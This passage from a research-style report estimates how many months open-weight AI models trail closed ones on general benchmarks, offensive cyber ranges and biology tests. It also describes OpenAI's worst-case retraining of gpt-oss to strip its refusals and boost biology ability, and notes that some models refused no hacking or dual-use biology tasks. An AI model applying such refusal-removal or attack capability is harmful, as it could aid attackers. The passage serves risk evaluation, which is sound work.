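| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

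V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, as DeepSeek's figures suggested. It was well behind on the last three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. The questions for PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are not public. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores mean that Claude Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds.

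Readers might suspect CAISI of choosing tests that favour American models. It is a US government body instructed to assess Chinese AI, and it announced its 2025 results in a press release in which the commerce secretary said that American AI dominates. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. That rules out picking tests afterwards to suit a conclusion, but the benchmarks may still have been the wrong ones to choose.

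Poor hosting could also have lowered V4 Pro's scores. CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence that the model was working properly, but weaker evidence for tasks where it acts as an agent, because those also depend on the software around the model and how many tokens it may use. The comparison was fair in that CAISI gave every model the same software and token budget, but a different set-up might have suited V4 Pro better.

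CAISI's equal weighting of its five fields is harder to defend. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted for a fifth of the total. Hacking counted for another fifth, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from only some of the challenges. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics would reasonably conclude that V4 Pro was much less than eight months behind.

Still, CAISI's result fits with the WeirdML finding that lags are about twice as long on private benchmarks. The 2.2-month figure is best understood as the lag on well-known public tests, and the eight-month figure as the lag on a mixture that includes unfamiliar ones. The eight-month figure is probably the better guide to how a model will do on a new problem.

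GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June 2026, and the estimates for it were closer together. yaroslavvb's tracker puts it 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and Cloutier and colleagues found it had just passed that model. Z.AI had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, however, it scored 42%, well below the older Claude Opus 4.6's 60%.

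The drop in the lag from eight months to six, in under two months, can't be used as a trend because the two figures come from different sets of tests. For its July assessment, CAISI dropped the abstract-reasoning benchmark, which had been one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and added a test of writing exploits. GLM-5.2 was also not much better than V4 Pro. It scored slightly lower on PortBench, and the two were within a couple of percentage points of each other on most of the other tests. The biggest difference was in hacking, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%.

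### Estimates since the summer of 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Its published scores made it seem to have caught up completely with closed models that were only seven to 49 days old. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, listed the closed models' release dates and argued that the scores did not show parity. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. Raschka put the lag at 95 days, counting from when the weights became public. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

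The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the score gap at 5 ECI points on 1 September, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8 for the early part of the year. It also fits trends to METR's time horizons and finds a lag of about 4.4 months, with the time horizon doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months (this report's calculation). This is the same kind of extrapolation as Dborin's line, but Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

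Later that month Epoch AI reported on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones. The test measures a narrow skill, but it was new, so developers had had little chance to prepare for it.

In the latest estimate of the lag on general capability, from December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached at the start of September. By 3 December, the highest closed-model score had risen to 368. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it did not advance the open-weight frontier.

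### How to test for a trend

The simplest test is to plot each lag against its date and fit a line, but the 110 lags amount to far fewer independent observations. For example, R1 passed several levels that o1-preview had been the first to reach, and the WeirdML data show a lag of 4.3 months for each one. If DeepSeek had published R1 a month later, all of those lags would have been a month longer. A better way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole releases, keeping all the lags from a release together, which would give a wider range for the trend.

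Raschka gives figures for three open-weight leaders from R1 onwards: 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This decline could be due to chance, because three numbers in random order will run from highest to lowest one time in six.

The trend changes again if the series starts with Llama 3.1, which was only 71 days behind in July 2024. The lag barely changed between Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it halved between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The starting point matters just as much in the other studies. The lag is longest at DeepSeek V3 in yaroslavvb's series, while in the WeirdML researchers' series it is shortest around R1, which came out less than a month after V3. A series will nearly always show a decline if it starts at its highest point and a rise if it starts at its lowest. People ask what has happened "since R1" because R1 was remarkable, which is a reason to expect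 later lags to be longer than R1's even if nothing has changed.

Lags on release day also have to be kept apart from averages over time, since the lag keeps growing between open-weight records. If L is the lag on release day and T is the time between open-weight records, and both stay constant, then

average lag = L + T/2.

Suppose every new open-weight leader is three months behind the frontier on release, then falls further behind until the next one replaces it. The average lag is six months if a new leader appears every six months, and four months if one appears every two. More frequent releases would therefore shorten the average lag even if each new model was no closer to the frontier on release than the last. yaroslavvb's tracker gives release-day lags and Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is a daily average, so the tracker's lags would tend to be shorter even if both used the same index.

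It also helps to list how long open-weight models took to reach particular closed models.

| Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Wait | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 14 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 months | Raschka |
| o3 (April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
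| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8.4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2.1 months | Raschka |

The author calculated the waits for o3 and GPT-5. In the table, the lag appears to have been short at R1, grown during 2025 and shrunk again in 2026. This would explain why the WeirdML researchers, whose data stop in the first half of 2026, saw it growing. But the rows use different scales. For GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, the Intelligence Index gave much shorter lags than CAISI did, and the last row comes from the same company's Progress Index, so some of the apparent drop from six months to two is probably due to the change of scale. The table also leaves out closed models that open-weight models haven't matched yet, such as Fable 5.2,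 and their waits could be longer.

### A shorter lag with the same score gap

The lag can shrink without open-weight models getting any closer in score. Before reasoning models, the closed frontier gained 6 ECI points a year, so a 7-point gap equaled a lag of 14 months. At the later pace of 14 points a year, the same gap equals a lag of six months. That drop would look like open-weight developers catching up, even though they had only kept pace with a faster frontier.

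This seems to be a large part of what happened. Epoch AI's average score gap was 7 points for 2023 to 2025 and 8 points for early 2026. These averages show no narrowing, but the first is too uncertain to rule out a change in either direction. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, which is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, but "the months are denser now".

Open-weight models also fell further behind when the lag is measured in closed-model releases, even though the lag in months shrank. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that leading closed models came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1, long enough for about two closed releases, and 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, long enough for nearly three (this report's calculation). Interconnects, a newsletter on open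 models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Faster progress at the frontier gives defenders less time before anyone can download a model with a given ability, but it isn't evidence that open-weight developers are about to catch up.

### Which claims hold up

Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and the best-supported claim is that they no longer take that long to match a leading closed model. All the later waits in the table are under ten months, measured on three different scales. R1 explains only part of this change, since Llama 3.1 was already close to the frontier six months earlier. The faster pace of closed models also explains some of it.

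The evidence that the lag has narrowed since R1 is much weaker. Indexes made up mostly of public benchmarks do show shorter lags in the second half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Mozilla's 5-point score gap suggests that the faster frontier is not the only reason. But that gap was measured on a single day, soon after two major open-weight releases. R1 was 130 days behind on release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. This difference of about a month is small compared with the disagreement between indexes, which was almost six months for V4 Pro.

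Coding has the strongest case for a real narrowing, with Dborin's drop from 15 months to one or two. Even this may hold only for familiar tests. On PortBench, whose tasks are private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% in July 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. (Hacking is a separate matter, and there AISI has measured a narrowing on its own tests.)

The claim that the lag has been growing since R1 was reasonable when the WeirdML researchers made it, and the long waits for open models to match o3 and GPT-5 support it for 2025. The indexes suggest that it stopped being true during 2026. We don't yet know whether the same is true on private benchmarks, because the WeirdML study and CAISI's assessments both predate the release of Kimi K3's weights. Until someone runs similar tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months is a fair estimate of the lag on public benchmarks, and six to eight months is a safer estimate for unfamiliar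 tasks.

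## The lag on offensive cyber tasks

AISI has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023, and closed models have consistently performed best. Its first published estimate of the lag, in July 2026, put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. When AISI repeated the exercise in December, the lag had hardly changed, although the best open-weight models had become much better at hacking. Testers using quite different methods have reached similar figures.

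### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the models' average success rates.

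GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. It kept up with them at all four levels of difficulty, not only on average. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones when AISI ran its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

The other test used The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges. It represents a company with about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI recorded how many steps it completed.

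On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it came out. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on the network, outside the range in AISI's headline. That range applies to GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network.

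The open-weight models were also cheaper, even on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so its own costs may have been different. AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, but someone with a fixed budget could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help only on tasks that V4-Pro sometimes solves.

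### Why the network gave a longer lag

Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 95%, and that a single failure ends the run. Over 32 steps, the first model would complete the whole attack 52% of the time and the second 19%.

Multiplying success rates across steps explains why scores are further apart on a cyber range, but not why the lag in months is longer. The lag depends only on how the models rank, and multiplying their success rates doesn't change the ranking. If GLM-5.2 were as reliable as Opus 4.6 on every step, it would match Opus 4.6 over 32 steps too.

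One likely reason for the longer lag is that carrying out a whole attack also requires a model to plan, keep track of what it has found over millions of tokens, and recover from dead ends. Open-weight models may be further behind at this than at the individual hacking steps. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, is consistent with this explanation. It found that GLM-5.2 did better on self-contained tasks than on attacks with several stages or open-ended research into real software.

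The measured lag also depends on how testers decide that two models are level. With 70 tasks, chance alone can move a score by several percentage points, so a closed model slightly better than the open one will look comparable to it. That closed model is likely to be newer than a true match, which makes the measured lag shorter. A long attack can separate the two models more clearly, and the tester then has to match the open model to an older closed one, which makes the measured lag longer.

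AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence. Its other ranges gave broadly similar results, but it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The number of completed steps also doesn't show whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of the task after hours of work. Because the steps come in order, one unusually awkward step can stop a model that could complete most of the later ones.

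For a forecast, though, the range measures the more relevant ability. OpenAI's High threshold refers to running whole operations, and solving separate puzzles, however many, doesn't show that a model can do that. A forecaster interested in whole attacks should have given more weight to GLM-5.2's seven-month lag on the range than to its four-month lag on the puzzles, although the longer figure was less certain.

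### Kimi K3 and a faster frontier

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave an early indication of whether open-weight models were making the same jump.

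On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the most reliable of them completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten.

The agencies also used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working exploit. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

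The agencies reported scores but no lag in months. Results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate. K3 averaged 17 steps, while in AISI's tests that spring Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 and Mythos Preview 22. The lag is about three and a half months if counted from Mythos Preview in April, which outscored K3, to the planned release of K3's weights. It is between five and six months if counted from Opus 4.6 in February, which K3 only just beat.

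The agencies therefore described K3 as "significantly below" the frontier, but it was not unusually far behind in time. Closed models had improved so quickly since April that a lag of a few months now produced a very large gap in scores.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, the agencies ran only some of their tests and based their overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. K3's built-in safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the work.

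### Three harder networks

Once closed models could complete The Last Ones, AISI built several harder ranges. It used three of them for the comparison in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June and represented the closed frontier at that time. The scores below come from *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

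| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with basic protections, attacked from inside in 23 steps | Completed 3 of 10 runs; average step 20 | Completed 2 of 10 runs; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: a similar but better protected network, attacked from outside | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none of 10 runs; best run reached step 21 |
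| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no planted route in | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held". K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, towards the lower end of July's range. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 4 November, nearly five months after Mythos 5 came out. In July, AISI had said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that closed models made in April. By November, open-weight models had come close to matching those jumps, on harder networks than The Last Ones.

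K3.1 Pro also did not refuse any of the tasks, although Moonshot had said it reduced the model's offensive cyber ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI tested the model as Moonshot released it, and switched off Mythos 5's safeguards to make the comparison fair.

Each successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, the total cost per completed attack, including failures, was roughly $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced.

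The match with Mythos 5 is tentative, because AISI did too few runs to detect a modest difference between the models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Counting from the release of Mythos 5 may also understate the lag. The benchmark results in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* suggest that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview could have done as well as K3.1 Pro on these networks, closed models reached that level in April, and the lag was about seven months by the time K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

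The best closed models have advanced considerably since June, as their results on Zero Energy show. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs it finished, with a twelfth stopped by a technical fault, and that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An early set-up mistake let the models reach some internal resources that AISI had meant to put off limits, but neither obtained login details that way.

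The best open-weight model AISI has tested fails every time on a network that the best closed models always break into. No open-weight model is known to have reached this level, so only a minimum lag can be given. OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra met its Critical threshold, so by 8 December the lag was already more than three months. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

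However, K3.1 Pro's score of zero gives little idea of how close it is to breaking in. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero, and a model that could break in one time in ten would still fail 12 runs in a row 28% of the time. A range that models solve either always or never can show when a model can break in, but it gives hardly any warning beforehand.

### What CAISI and Epoch AI found

CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies the same four-month lag that AISI found on short tasks. CAISI based this on a combined scale that included results from several hacking benchmarks. The two main ones in its July report were ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles.

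| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI scored ExploitBench by counting up to 16 signs of progress on each flaw, so GLM-5.2's score of 21.4%, about half of GPT-5.5's, doesn't mean that it fully exploited a fifth of the flaws. The table also shows that hacking involves different skills, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind it on the puzzles. A combined scale hides such differences, and a model's lag may depend on the mix of benchmarks.

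Graphistry and Semgrep, which sell security software, found GLM-5.2 much closer to the frontier. In their own tests of investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, it was on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In ExploitBench, by contrast, the model already knows where the flaw is and has to build an exploit for it. GLM-5.2 could therefore be as good as closed models at finding flaws and still be months behind at exploiting them. That would help defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws.

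Epoch AI measured a longer lag in October, of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model on its Cyber ECI, a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity, was Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4's 157 from March but below the 162 and 165 that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored in April. They put the closed frontier at 171, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied.

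The evidence that open-weight models trail further in hacking than in general capability is weak. The hacking lag of six to seven months is longer than the four-month average Epoch AI found for general capability earlier in the year, but that average would have been six months under a stricter matching rule.

The Cyber ECI figure also isn't directly comparable with AISI's. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, so their lag includes any time since GLM-5.3 came out, while AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. Some Cyber ECI scores depend on only a few tests, and a difference of two or three points may not mean much. K3.1 Pro appeared just as the estimate came out, so it could not have affected the result.

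### Measuring the lag in working hours

Lyptus Research measured the lag using the time that tasks take a person. Its 2026 study used 291 hacking tasks, with time estimates that drew on the work of ten security professionals. The tasks ranged from simple commands to well-known hacking competitions and real vulnerabilities, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*. Lyptus estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

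The best closed models tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had horizons of about three hours. Horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind.

The lag and the doubling time happen to be the same number, which makes the lag easy to interpret. If the frontier doubles every D months and an open-weight model's horizon is h while the frontier's is H, then

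lag = D × log₂(H / h).

A lag of one doubling time means H is twice h. GLM-5 could therefore handle tasks that take an expert roughly an hour and a half, about half as long as the tasks the best closed models could handle.

These figures depend heavily on the token budget. With ten million tokens instead of two million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's rate. Testers who give a closed model five times as many tokens as an open-weight one can therefore create a lag larger than the one they are trying to measure. AISI's check on the full 96 tasks is reassuring, because the matches stayed the same when every model had more tokens.

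Horizons from different studies can't be compared directly either. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used an early version of this method and found that the best models in mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would have been under 20 minutes by early 2026, not three hours. Most of the difference must come from how the studies were done. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists as one limitation that models had only one attempt at each task. The rates of improvement in the two studies are much closer than the horizons.

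### Whether the cyber lag has narrowed since 2025

AISI's figures suggest that the lag narrowed clearly, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Both ranges come from one organisation with a consistent interest in the question, so they are better evidence than a comparison between different indexes. But AISI hasn't published the 2025 results in detail, and the two ranges overlap slightly.

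In CAISI's scores from late 2025, the lag depends heavily on the benchmark. On CVE-Bench, which uses real vulnerabilities, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 50.5%, while Claude Opus 4, which is more than five months older, scored 66.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, released less than three months after Opus 4, scored 49.5% to Opus 4's 46.9%. GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, and CAISI found no open-weight model close to it on either benchmark.

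A faster closed frontier may explain most of the narrowing. AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, using a stricter standard of 80% reliability. It estimated in November 2025 that they were doubling every eight months, then revised that to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, AISI reports. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend.

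If open-weight models stay one doubling behind closed models, as GLM-5 was in the Lyptus study, their lag would be eight months at the older doubling rate and 4.7 months at the newer one. That drop is close to the change AISI measured, but open-weight models would still manage tasks only half as long as closed models could.

A reasonable range for the lag in 2026 is four to seven months, and the testers' agreement on that range is more convincing than any single result. For whole attacks, the December study suggests a lag of about five months, measured to the release of the weights, or about seven if Mythos Preview had already reached K3.1 Pro's level. The table uses each tester's own method of measuring the lag, except for Kimi K3, whose lag comes from the step counts above.

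| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | Not published | 6–10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5 | Time horizon on 291 tasks | Closed frontier | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | AISI |
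| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 3.5 to 6 months | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months | Barry |
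| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4.5 months | Faisal |
| None by 8 December 2026 | Completing Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | More than 3 months | AISI |

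## The lag on biology and chemistry tests

There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking, and even less on chemistry. AISI and Epoch AI have both published estimates of the cyber lag in months. The nearest equivalent for biology comes from SaferAI, a safety non-profit that compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks, but it gives no scores. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after GPT-5.5, so "a few months" can't simply be the time between their releases.

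SaferAI's result on refusals is clearer. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both medical and harmful applications. It also refused none of the hacking tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish running the cyber benchmark on it.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 gives a lag for cyber capabilities but not for biology. CAISI asked the model sensitive biology questions, but it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether its answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models.

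Secrecy is one reason for the shortage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the biology tests that each company runs, and at least one of OpenAI's is unpublished. Secrecy can keep dangerous details from spreading, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that it also makes results hard to check or compare.

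Developers of open-weight models also tend to compare them with other open-weight models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's coding model did no better on biology and chemistry than three other open-weight models. This is the right comparison for judging marginal risk, but calculating the lag requires a closed model's score as well.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

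The most thorough comparison of open and closed models in biology is still the one OpenAI made before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it to cause harm, whereas developers had usually tested whether an open-weight model refused harmful requests as released. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch.

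They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology questions, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They had noticed early on that the model was weak at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so some of the training data targeted that skill.

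The retrained model took four biology tests that OpenAI uses and four from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Wallace and colleagues compared it with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the test of unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Human experts were still better at debugging protocols. On most of OpenAI's tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well as the released gpt-oss without browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much.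 This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The comparison probably makes gpt-oss look stronger than it is relative to other open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss. Retraining matters a lot. On one test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests. OpenAI was also judging its own release, though its study was much more demanding than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests.

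o3 came out in April 2025, so the SecureBio results imply a lag of just under four months. But by then o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model in biology. OpenAI had rated o3 below the High threshold, and in July it began treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### How later open-weight models compare

SecureBio's tests allow a rough comparison of open-weight and closed models in 2026. SecureBio ran them on GPT-5.5 shortly before the model's release in April, with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the American company Reflection AI, gives scores for 13 open-weight models, including Beam. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory work, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens of concern, and World-Class Biology (WCB) tests rare specialist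 knowledge through written answers. The lags below are this report's own calculations.

| Test | Human reference | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model | Lag at GPT-5.5's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 33% | 56.2% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | About 3 months at most |
| HPCT | 31% | 64.7% | Beam, 61% | More than 6 months |
| WCB | 14% | 53.2% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | More than 6 months |

The two organisations ran the tests separately, possibly with different settings, and Reflection AI used three open-weight models to grade the WCB answers. MBCT has 200 questions, so a different set could easily change a score by three points. The three-month lag therefore depends on a lead that may be due to chance. On WCB, Kimi K3 scores more than five points below GPT-5.5, which suggests that open-weight models are further behind on rarer knowledge.

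Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known test in this group, can't be used to measure the lag because the models answered different sets of questions. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test of 322 questions, many with images. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, scored 56.4% on 107 text-only questions from a later version.

Refusals also make the comparison harder. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of HPCT questions, so its score is a poor measure of what it knows. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of WCB questions and got 56.2% of the rest right, or about 47% of the whole test. Kimi K3 reached the lower figure seven and a half months after GPT-5.2's release, but no open-weight model had reached the higher one by November 2026, more than ten months after the release. Neither figure is clearly right, since the questions GPT-5.2 refused may have been unusually hard or easy.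 Counting refusals as wrong answers makes closed models look weaker than they are and the lag look shorter.

The only chemistry results are from WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. The 13 open-weight models Reflection AI tested scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. GLM-5.3 came first, less than a point ahead of GLM-5.2. Reflection AI did not test any closed models, so the results don't show how far open-weight models trail closed ones in chemistry. The questions are also public, so anyone can train on them, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss.

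### What a saturated test does to the lag

A test is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. HPCT is close to saturated for open-weight models. The top five score within one percentage point of each other, and because the test has 100 questions, chance alone could move a score by about five points. Beam came first on HPCT but only eighth on MBCT and WCB.

Saturation usually makes the lag look too short, because open-weight models score about the same as much newer and better closed ones. On CAISI's combined scale, GLM-5.2 was level only with GPT-5.2, from the previous December. But in CAISI's results on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, it scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, with a standard error of about two points on each.

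Once an open-weight model scores 100% on a test, the test can't measure any later progress by closed models. Three open-weight models have already scored 100% on a DNA design task from ABC-Bench, SecureBio's set of tasks for AI agents. The task could still show how long they took to reach that level.

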